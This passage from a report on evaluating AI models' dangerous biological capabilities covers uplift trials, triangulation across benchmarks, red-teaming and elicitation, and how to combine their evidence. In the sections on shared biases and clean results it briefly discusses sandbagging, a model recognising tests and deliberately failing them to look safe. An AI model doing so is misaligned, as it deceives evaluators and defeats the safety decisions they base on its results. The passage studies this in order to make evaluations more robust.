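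The stricter threshold suits a scientific claim that a model causes uplift. It would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because a developer could dismiss a result that was significant at the 1% level. The guidelines themselves discourage such pass-or-fail readings and recommend reporting effect sizes with intervals. The upper end of the interval is what matters for ruling out uplift.

### What can go wrong in a trial

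Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but control participants may then use AI themselves. They can easily get a model, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that controls may use a model after hours or pick up its advice from participants they know. If a fifth of the harvester controls secretly used the model and benefited fully, the expected gap would shrink from 10 points to 8, and detecting it would take over 50% more people. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that evaluators can hand out locked-down laptops, keep the groups apart, monitor participants, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit to cheating.

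Control participants who follow the rules may still get AI help through search engines, unless evaluators block it or limit the control group to older tools, as OpenAI's 2021 baseline would require. If evaluators instead update the baseline every year, they may miss a gradual increase in risk. For example, three successive models might each raise beginners' success rate by five percentage points over what they could achieve with the other resources available at the time. No single trial would look alarming, but the success rate would be 15 points higher than before the first model.

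Dropout can bias the result if it differs between the groups. Suppose 10 of the 40 unsuccessful harvester controls go home early and the evaluators count only those who stay. The control group's success rate rises from 20% (10/50) to 25% (10/40), and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 5. (The guidelines give a similar example, in which the weakest controls leave, but wrongly say that this would inflate the effect.) In this case, the evaluators can avoid the problem by counting everyone originally assigned to each group and treating dropouts as failures.

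Participants inevitably know whether they have the model. The control group may get discouraged, which inflates the measured uplift, or try harder to compensate, which reduces it. People with the model may also do better simply because they expect to. Paskov and colleagues observe that evaluators can treat such expectations either as a distortion or as part of realistic use. An attacker who trusts a model may persist for longer, which is some reason to leave that effect in a misuse trial. Graders don't need to know which group produced the work they are marking.

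The model can also change. One interviewee found that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer accessible. If this happens partway through a trial, participants in the same group may effectively get different treatments. Developers can prevent this by keeping one version available until the trial ends.

They cannot stop the results from ageing, however. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, with a regression such as

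U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is its estimated weight. Evaluators could then forecast a new model's uplift within days and run a trial only when the forecast passed a set level. At present they have very few trials from which to estimate the weights. Saturated benchmarks would also be no help in forecasting differences between new models.

Several of these problems, including cheating, AI in search results and unskilled users, tend to make the measured uplift too small. A null result is therefore weaker evidence of no uplift than its confidence interval suggests. A positive result is harder to attribute to flaws in the trial, but it can still occur because the control group is discouraged, or because only the group with the model gets extra training or better software.

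### The Los Alamos pilot

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical tests at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only internet access, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results came out. Participants had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and participants who failed could try once more.

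The results depend on what counts as success:

| Measure | Internet only | With o1 | Difference | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points | 1.33 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1.5 |

Even the largest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. If the model had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a gap of at least 40 points in either direction about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

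Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and volunteers found its interruptions distracting. These problems seemed to disappear with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

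They conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide the task into segments, let everyone attempt each one, and record the number and kind of mistakes. They add that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer.

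The first reason is the weaker one. Evaluators assign participants at random because people differ, and those differences mean a trial needs more participants but don't make the comparison meaningless. The point about regulators may be correct, but developers do compare results with thresholds when they decide on safeguards. For that purpose, a description of how a beginner succeeded with the model doesn't show whether the same person would have succeeded without it.

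Romero-Severson and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb for the number of participants. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, about 100 people should get the model, so that evaluators can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such success is 63% with 100 people and 95% with about 300. Evaluators would also need a control group to tell whether the model contributed to the success.

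Observation has a further weakness when the stakes are high, because evaluators who record dozens of measures can find some that make the model look dangerous and others that make it look harmless. In the Los Alamos table, for example, U ranges from 1.33 to 3 among the same ten people. Preregistration limits this freedom by having evaluators publish their main measure and planned analysis before they have results. A public plan for a bioweapons study could itself be dangerous, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep such plans in a secure registry and review the methods before data collection begins.

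Evaluators can both test whether a model helps people and describe where people get stuck. The guidelines call for one main outcome chosen in advance, along with screen recordings, chat logs and interviews that help explain it. For the longer term, Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves propose running large studies, finding the points at which models help people, and turning those into benchmarks to run on every new model. But if evaluators can recruit only ten participants, a description of where people got stuck is more useful than a significance test that is almost certain to find no effect.

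### METR's trials with software developers

METR's trials of AI coding tools show how a sound design can stop working as people come to depend on AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each programmer with themselves. The measure was

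S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The slowdown was 34% in the raw averages, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, so METR adjusted for this using the programmers' forecasts. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 screen recordings.

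Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from programmers who knew large, mature projects so well. The tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now long out of date, so the slowdown is a historical result. But the programmers misjudged how the tools affected their speed, which is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed last spring typically reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR considers such surveys cheap and useful, but suspects some of the answers are too high.

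METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to reduce the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. But METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

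Such tasks would have shown a 90% time saving, but they never entered the trial. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task took, and one programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

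Randomising people instead of tasks would stop participants from choosing tasks to suit themselves, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to join. Misuse trials could have a similar problem if beginners come to rely on AI as heavily as programmers do, because the people still willing to join a control group would be those who expect the least help from AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that avoids both problems. METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a program for further training of a model, and eight hours of active working time. Everyone also had AI, randomly assigned as either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4 ≈ 1.8. This design can show how much a new model adds to an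 older one, but not how much either helps compared with no AI, and a different task might give a different ratio.

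## Triangulation: when several methods strengthen a conclusion

Benchmarks, red-teaming, elicitation studies and uplift trials can all mislead, but often for different reasons. Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods whose likely errors differ. According to Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, surveyors have used the technique since at least the 1600s to calculate distances they cannot easily measure from ones they can. Researchers similarly use several imperfect results to infer an answer they cannot easily measure. If three methods with unrelated flaws all suggest that a model is dangerous, a real danger is a more likely explanation than three separate mistakes.

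Repeating a single method does not strengthen a conclusion as much as combining different methods can, because every repetition can share the same error. By several estimates, only around 40% of published findings replicate reliably, but Munafò and Davey Smith (2018) argue in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence* that more replication would not be enough. For example, biologists often measure a cell's activity by how much fluorescent protein it produces. If the chemical they are testing is itself fluorescent, which Munafò and Davey Smith report has happened, every repetition will give the same wrong answer. Similarly, running a multiple-choice test ten times gives a more precise estimate of how well a model picks answers from a list, but does not show whether the model could produce those answers without the list.

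### Separating the ability from the test

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score depends partly on what the test is about and partly on its format. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a test is reliable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it is valid. Campbell and Fiske see reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, because methods can be more or less independent of each other.

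They separate trait from method by measuring several traits with several methods and calculating all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, which they call convergent validity. These measurements should also correlate more strongly with each other than with measurements of different traits, which is part of what they call discriminant validity.

Many tests fail to measure what they are meant to measure. In a 1934 study, researchers assessed schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits using classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The classmates were probably rating how much they liked each child. Anyone who had seen only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children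 are honest.

Evaluators could check tests of dangerous abilities in the same way. They could measure several models' ability in virology and chemistry, using both a multiple-choice test and experts' ratings of the models' help with practical problems in each subject. If the multiple-choice scores in the two subjects correlate strongly, but the virology scores correlate only weakly with the virology ratings, the multiple-choice virology test mainly measures something other than virology. A developer that tests only biology, or uses only one format, cannot detect this. PropensityBench passed one such check, because its measure of unsafe tendencies was largely unrelated to models' general ability.

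### Real and illusory agreement

The sociologist Norman Denzin distinguishes four types of triangulation, which vary the data, the investigators, the theories or the methods. Varying the methods can mean using several versions of one method or several different methods. Adding a second red team would vary the investigators, running five multiple-choice tests would use versions of one method, and combining a benchmark with an uplift trial would use two different methods.

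Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, thinks each method shows "a different slice of reality", so he does not expect the results to agree. He values triangulation for the depth it adds, not as a way to check findings. This makes sense for a study of what a neighbourhood means to its residents. But a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether beginners could make a weapon with its model, which is a question of fact. Denzin's point is still useful, because a benchmark and a trial measure different things, and evaluators shouldn't treat every difference between their results as a contradiction.

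The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. His *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) uses reliability theory to explain why such results deserve more trust. An argument with m steps, each with an independent chance p of being wrong, is sound with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks as the argument gets longer. If k independent arguments support a conclusion and each fails with probability q, the probability that they all fail is qᵏ, which shrinks as k grows.

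The argument from a benchmark score to a risk has at least three links: from score to ability, from ability to real use, and from real use to risk. If each link has a 20% chance of being wrong, the argument is sound with probability 0.8³ ≈ 51%. Two such arguments with nothing in common would both fail 0.49² ≈ 24% of the time. If both rely on the same assumptions about the attacker, and so share the last link, the chance that both fail rises to about 30%. Adding more arguments that share this link can never bring the chance that all of them fail below 20%.

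Wimsatt calls agreement "illusory" robustness when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent. He warns that even the best investigators can miss this mistake for a long time, partly because the methods may hide one another's biases.

### Errors that point in opposite directions

Epidemiologists have worked out the most detailed rules for triangulation, because they often cannot run the trial that would settle a question. Lawlor and colleagues propose five minimum criteria:

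- researchers compare at least two approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated;
- the approaches address the same underlying question;
- the comparison allows for how long, and when, people were exposed to the suspected cause;
- researchers state the main sources of bias in each approach;
- where they can, they also state the direction of each bias, and ideally some of the biases run in opposite directions.

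One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Studies that follow children as they grow up find that breastfed children tend to have a lower body mass index. But in Britain, better-off mothers breastfeed more, which could explain the pattern. Researchers found no such association in a group of poorer countries where breastfeeding is not linked to wealth in this way. In Belarus, researchers randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme markedly increased breastfeeding but had no effect on the children's body mass index at six and a half or eleven and a half.

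A result is stronger evidence when it goes against the expected bias of the method that produced it. The Belarus result is especially persuasive because the trial's most likely bias was in the opposite direction. The programme might have encouraged healthy habits in general, which would have made the children slimmer even if breastfeeding did nothing.

Lawlor and colleagues also used a negative control, an outcome that the suspected cause could not plausibly affect. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese, but the association was just as strong between breastfeeding and parents not reporting pigeons getting into the home. Some other difference between the families therefore probably explained both associations. An uplift trial could similarly include a short task on which the model is no help. If the people with the model do better on that task too, they may be more motivated than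 a discouraged control group.

Different study designs can still share a bias. To find out whether cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can run a trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, or study people with gene variants that act on the same biological path. If acting on that path also protects the heart in some other way, researchers will wrongly attribute that benefit to cholesterol in both studies. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not count the two studies as separate lines of evidence.

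Results can also differ because the studies measured different things. Three kinds of study found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the effect was largest in genetic studies and smallest in drug trials. The known biases would have produced roughly the opposite pattern. Duration was a better explanation, since genetic differences act for a lifetime and the trials lasted an average of 4.6 years. Similarly, a trial of last year's model with people who have barely used AI measures something different from a benchmark run on this year's model.

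When methods err in opposite directions, their results can give a range for the true value. Suppose the harvester manufacturer assumes that beginners could act on everything the model gets right in the quiz, and forecasts an uplift of 25 percentage points. The trial, whose beginners had rarely used AI, showed 10. If each figure errs only in the expected direction, and ignoring chance, the true uplift is between 10 and 25 points. That is below a threshold of 30 and above a threshold of 5, but it could be on either side of a threshold of 15. Averaging the two figures would not help. Lawlor and colleagues reject simple pooling in such cases because it assumes that every study is unbiased.

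Evaluators have to name the expected biases before they see the results, for the same reason they have to justify a method in advance. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* likewise treats triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary approaches and then interpreting the results together. Lawlor and colleagues accept that some biases become apparent only once analysis begins. Evaluators can still report those, as long as they say which biases they had predicted.

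### The arithmetic of combined evidence

Suppose evaluators start with odds of 1 to 10 that a model is dangerous, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. They run two tests, and both give a positive result, meaning one that points to danger. Each positive result is five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and evaluators multiply the odds by it. After one test, the odds are 5 to 10, or about 33%. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the second result multiplies the odds again:

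(1/10) × 5 × 5 = 25/10, a probability of 25/35 ≈ 71%.

If the second test only repeats the first, the probability stays at 33%. Both cases would look the same in a system card, as two tests with two alarming results.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out when it is legitimate to multiply. Write E₁ and E₂ for the two positive results. Then

P(E₁ and E₂ | dangerous) = P(E₁ | dangerous) × P(E₂ | dangerous),

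and the same must hold for safe models. Two good tests will naturally agree across a mixed group of models, because both tend to be positive for the dangerous ones. The condition is that among safe models, a false alarm on one test doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely, and that among dangerous models, a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the other more likely.

Even slight dependence matters. Suppose each test is positive for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, which gives the ratio of 5. Let c be the share of cases in which the second test simply copies the first. In the rest, the two are independent. The combined ratio is

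0.5 × [c + 0.5(1 − c)] / (0.1 × [c + 0.1(1 − c)]).

| How often the second test copies the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 71% |
| 10% of cases | 14.5 | 59% |
| 20% of cases | 10.7 | 52% |
| 50% of cases | 6.8 | 41% |
| Always | 5 | 33% |

Two independent tests would both raise a false alarm for 1% of safe models. If the second test copies the first's result in 10% of cases, that rate nearly doubles to 1.9%, and the second test loses nearly a third of its contribution.

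In unusual cases, two results that each support a claim can count against it together. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, 40% have blond hair and 40% have type A blood. The murderer has both. Either clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla, but only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability from 50% to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived. A more realistic case might be near-perfect scores on two old public benchmarks. Either score alone suggests ability, but together they might suggest that the questions had leaked into the training data.

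### What the four methods share

Methods that look different may all depend on one doubtful step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists later decided that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the agreement to a shared technique for preparing samples. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty published six kinds of evidence that the substance which transforms one type of bacteria into another is DNA. Critics objected that all six came from samples purified in the same way, which might have contained traces of protein. Avery and his colleagues were right about DNA, but the objection was reasonable because an impure sample could have distorted the results of every test.

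Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 had a similar bottleneck, because several automated scores and much of the expert evidence came from the earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic's check on the final model was therefore worth more than another round of tests on the earlier one. (A shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. Stegenga and Menon worry only about the doubtful ones.)

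Evaluators can list the biases of the four methods much as Lawlor and colleagues do for epidemiology. The direction of each bias depends on the claim being tested. The table below uses the claim that a model substantially raises a beginner's chance of making a known biological weapon.

| Method | What can overstate the danger | What can understate it | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No hands-on work; leaked questions | Refusals; faulty grading; little effort at elicitation | Overstates, once models have the knowledge |
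| Red-teaming | No comparison with a search engine; no test of whether a beginner could use the answer | Too little skill, time or access | A successful attack overstates; a clean result understates |
| Elicitation study | More help than an attacker would have | Failure to reach the model's best performance | Depends on whether evaluators aim for the model's upper limit or a realistic attacker |
| Uplift trial | Discouraged control group | Unskilled or unmotivated users; controls who use AI | Understates |

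Benchmarks and uplift trials complement each other because benchmarks tend to exaggerate risk, while trials tend to miss real effects. A low benchmark score is therefore reassuring, and a positive trial result is alarming. A high benchmark score with a null trial result is much harder to interpret, because the two biases could produce that combination whether or not the model is dangerous.

Some causes of error affect several methods at once:

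| Shared cause | Methods affected | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A threat model that omits a route to harm | All four | Model looks safer |
| One developer designs the tests and interprets the results | All that it runs in-house | Probably looks safer, if the developer wants to release the model |
| Sandbagging | All four | Looks safer |
| A tested version that refuses or underperforms | All four | Looks safer |
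| Overlapping test items | Benchmarks, and elicitation studies that reuse them | Either way, but the same way for each |
| The same faulty automated grader | Benchmarks, elicitation studies, automated red-teaming | Either way, but the same way for each |

Most of these shared causes make a model look safer, so for the same number of methods, agreement that a model is safe is usually weaker evidence than agreement that it is dangerous. A model that recognised the tests could look safe on four of them. It is harder to think of a single mistake that would make a benchmark, a red team and a trial with real beginners all indicate a danger that didn't exist.

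The usual advice, which *Triangulation in biomedical research* also gives, is to find the most important weakness in the existing evidence and look for evidence that doesn't share it. The paper warns that bias can come from shared data as well as from similar methods. By this reasoning, a developer that has run four tests in-house might gain more from having an outsider run one of them than from running a fifth itself.

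### Why five benchmarks are not five lines of evidence

Suppose a developer reports high scores on five multiple-choice biology benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the benchmarks were independent, the combined ratio would be 5⁵ = 3,125, and prior odds of 1 to 10 would become a probability of about 99.7%. But all five use the same format and leave out laboratory work, so if tests of this kind are too easy, all five scores will be too high.

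Let s be the chance that a shared flaw of this sort gives a harmless model high scores on every benchmark. The probability of five high scores from a harmless model is then at least s. From a dangerous model it is at most 1, so

combined likelihood ratio ≤ 1/s.

If s is 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, the probability of danger then cannot exceed 50%, however many such benchmarks the developer runs. A trial in which beginners carry out the work would avoid this limit, because the success of their experiments does not depend on how easy the benchmarks are.

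Clean results have a similar limit. If there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise and deliberately fail every test, then any number of clean results can reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of 20, for example from 1:10 to 1:200. To reduce the odds further, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Further training on a correct demonstration may provide such evidence, since it brought out hidden abilities in the auditing games.

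Lawlor and colleagues likewise don't count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation, because errors in the original measurements will affect every analysis. They still find it useful for checking whether a result depends on a particular statistical assumption. Similarly, five similar benchmarks can show that a score was not a fluke of one set of questions, and an elicitation study that reuses a benchmark's questions can show whether the score depends on the prompt.

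### When the methods disagree

So far the methods have mostly agreed. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that this is rare. Philosophers tend to choose examples from the great successes of science, where agreement is easy to see in hindsight. In ordinary research, different methods usually give conflicting results, and he argues that scientists have no principled rule for weighing them. He calls robustness "worse than useless" in difficult cases, because the conflict arises from having several kinds of evidence.

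His example is a dispute about how influenza spreads. Most clinicians believed it spread by contact, because outbreaks rarely reached people far from a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. A 2007 British guideline cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how that evidence was weighed. OpenAI's promise of a "holistic judgment" has the same weakness.

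Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent results, which contradict each other, from incongruent ones, which are in different "languages". Risk evaluations often produce incongruent results. A benchmark score of 0.58, a median expert rating of 2 and a null trial result can't be compared until someone translates each into a statement about what an attacker could do. Much of the argument about biological weapons, where high benchmark scores coexist with weak trial results, is about how to make that translation.

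Stegenga's claim that there is no rule is too strong in one respect. If evaluators know the likelihood ratios, they can multiply them whether or not the results agree, using ratios below 1 for reassuring results. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* also proposes rules for updating probabilities as new experimental results arrive. But Stegenga is right about current practice, because evaluators seldom have the numbers they need. For example, Kaur found that red-team success rates were missing from developers' reports.

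*Robust and Discordant Evidence (2022)* replies to Stegenga that robustness can still be useful as an aim of inquiry. On this view, disagreement between methods gives researchers a reason to find out which one went wrong. Explaining such failures was already the last step in Wimsatt's procedure. If a benchmark result is alarming and a trial result is not, evaluators can read the participants' conversations to see whether the model gave bad advice or people failed to follow good advice. But this takes time, and a developer may have to decide before the evaluators have an answer.

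### A vote among methods

*Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) defends using several methods to answer a question, including when they disagree. It starts with the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted to know household incomes in a district of Philadelphia in the 1890s. He had four ways of estimating them, including asking the family and judging by the look of the home, and trusted none completely. The paper interprets him as accepting whichever answer the most methods gave.

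Heesen and colleagues compare a triangulator, who accepts whichever answer most methods give and picks at random among tied answers, with a purist, who chooses one method and always believes it. In the case most favourable to the purist, one of three methods is always right and the other two guess at random among four answers. Someone who knew which method was right should use it alone. Someone who doesn't know, and picks a method at random, will be right with probability

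1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 8/16.

The triangulator is right with probability 9/16. Heesen and colleagues prove that the triangulator does at least as well for any number of methods and answers, as long as the bad methods guess independently.

A risk evaluation often has only two possible answers, that a model has reached a threshold or that it has not. If one method is perfect and the other two give random answers, a triangulator, who follows the majority, is right 75% of the time, and a purist, who picks one method at random, is right 67% of the time. But Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work, and such errors can reverse the result. If the two bad methods always give the same answer, the majority is wrong whenever they are, and the triangulator is right only 50% of the time. The triangulator's advantage disappears when one bad method's answer is copied from the other's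 in a third of cases. The four methods share many causes of error, so evaluators cannot assume that they are below that level.

Voting also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose three independent tests each flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and just one of them flags a model. The majority finds it safe. Starting from 1 to 10, the odds become

(1/10) × 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/40,

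which is a probability of about 2.4%. Kaur's example of a regulator considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. Someone with those priorities should hold the model back or add safeguards whenever the odds of danger are above 1 to 100, so they should overrule the vote.

Trpin argues in *Against methodological gambling* that researchers should withhold judgement when their methods disagree. He shows that, for someone who doesn't know which method to trust, this has a higher expected utility than taking a vote among the methods. A scientist can withhold judgement indefinitely, but a developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. The developer can leave the question open and still act cautiously, as Anthropic did when it could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold.

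Because missing a danger is so much worse than requiring unneeded safeguards, independence between tests matters much more for ruling a danger out than for ruling it in. The starting odds of 1 to 10 are already above the 1 to 100 threshold for safeguards, so the regulator would want them whether two positive results raise the probability to 33% or 71%. But suppose both tests are clean, and each clean result cuts the odds fivefold. If the tests are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 250, and the developer can release the model without extra safeguards. If the second test only repeats the first, the odds fall only to 1 to 50, which is still too high to release the model without them. A developer that cites several clean results as grounds for release therefore needs to show that the tests would not all have missed the same danger.

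## One biological question, several methods, different answers

Between early 2025 and late 2026, researchers used four methods to find out whether the AI models of mid-2025 helped beginners with hazardous biology. They compared a model with virologists on a written test, gave beginners problems to solve at a computer, and had other beginners attempt laboratory work for eight weeks. The written test and the computer study suggested danger, while the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the models. Another group then read the laboratory participants' conversations with the models to find out what had gone wrong.

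Differences between the models explain little of the disagreement. Beginners in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, at least part of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

### A model against virologists

The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which specialists averaged about 22%. Righetti recounted for METR that in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. After that, nobody could use this test to argue that the model knew less than the experts a beginner might consult.

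Beating nearly every specialist on this test does not mean that o3 was usually right, because the scoring is strict. Each question lists several statements, and respondents get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how well novices perform when they use the models themselves. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. For each problem, they had either a choice of leading models or only ordinary web resources, without AI summaries.

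The study used different designs for its two groups of participants. Ten people, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, with models on one task and without them on the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, usually on a single long task.

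Each of the ten participants worked both with and without the models, and those who had used the models first may have given up sooner without them. Most participants also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. Both factors may have made the models look more useful than they were.

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. With those rounded figures,

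odds ratio = (0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9,

which is close to the reported 4.16. The improvement is large on either measure.

The ratio is also large partly because the novices' starting score was very low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Someone guessing blindly would correctly answer about 6% of the questions with four statements and 3% of those with five, so the novices may have done little better than guessing without a model.

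Novices using models beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had one, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices also had more time for each question on these tests, up to 90 minutes compared with the experts' 15 to 30.

Models usually did better alone than with a novice using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% by themselves, and novices with models scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants probably rejected correct answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models beat even the best model, but a few participants had found questions from that test online, which makes the result hard to interpret.

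Participants were also poor judges of when they were right. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for equally confident people without models. Even with a model, a beginner in a laboratory could waste weeks on wrong advice that seemed certain.

The models gave no measurable benefit on one long virology design task. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping participants find the right information, and an attacker who already had that information would gain less from a model. The length of the task is a less likely explanation, since models raised the average score from 16.7%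 to 77.8% on one programming task that allowed up to five hours.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Participants had to do more in the large trial that Righetti helped run. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

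Hong and colleagues avoided several common problems with uplift trials. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, and the models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which could have blocked useful answers. The control group's laptops blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and people who dropped out counted as failures.

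Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

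Other measures from the same trial looked better for the models:

| Measure | Result | When the team chose it |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Before the trial, as the main outcome |
| Growing cells | 68.8% with models, 55.3% without; ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Planned as a secondary outcome |
| Time needed to grow cells | About six days less with models (1 to 11 days) | Planned as an exploratory outcome |
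| Intermediate milestones | More people with models reached them in three of four tasks; no difference was significant | Planned |
| Detailed steps | More people with models completed 21 of 22 steps | Exploratory |
| Pooled effect on a typical task | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | After seeing the results |

The pooled estimate comes from a statistical model that combines data from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and allows for differences between people and between tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help with a typical task of this kind. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Hong and colleagues had a good reason to pool the data, because there were too few successes to analyse the main outcome precisely. But they chose this analysis after seeing those results, so the pooled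 estimate is weaker evidence than an equally favourable result on the main outcome would have been.

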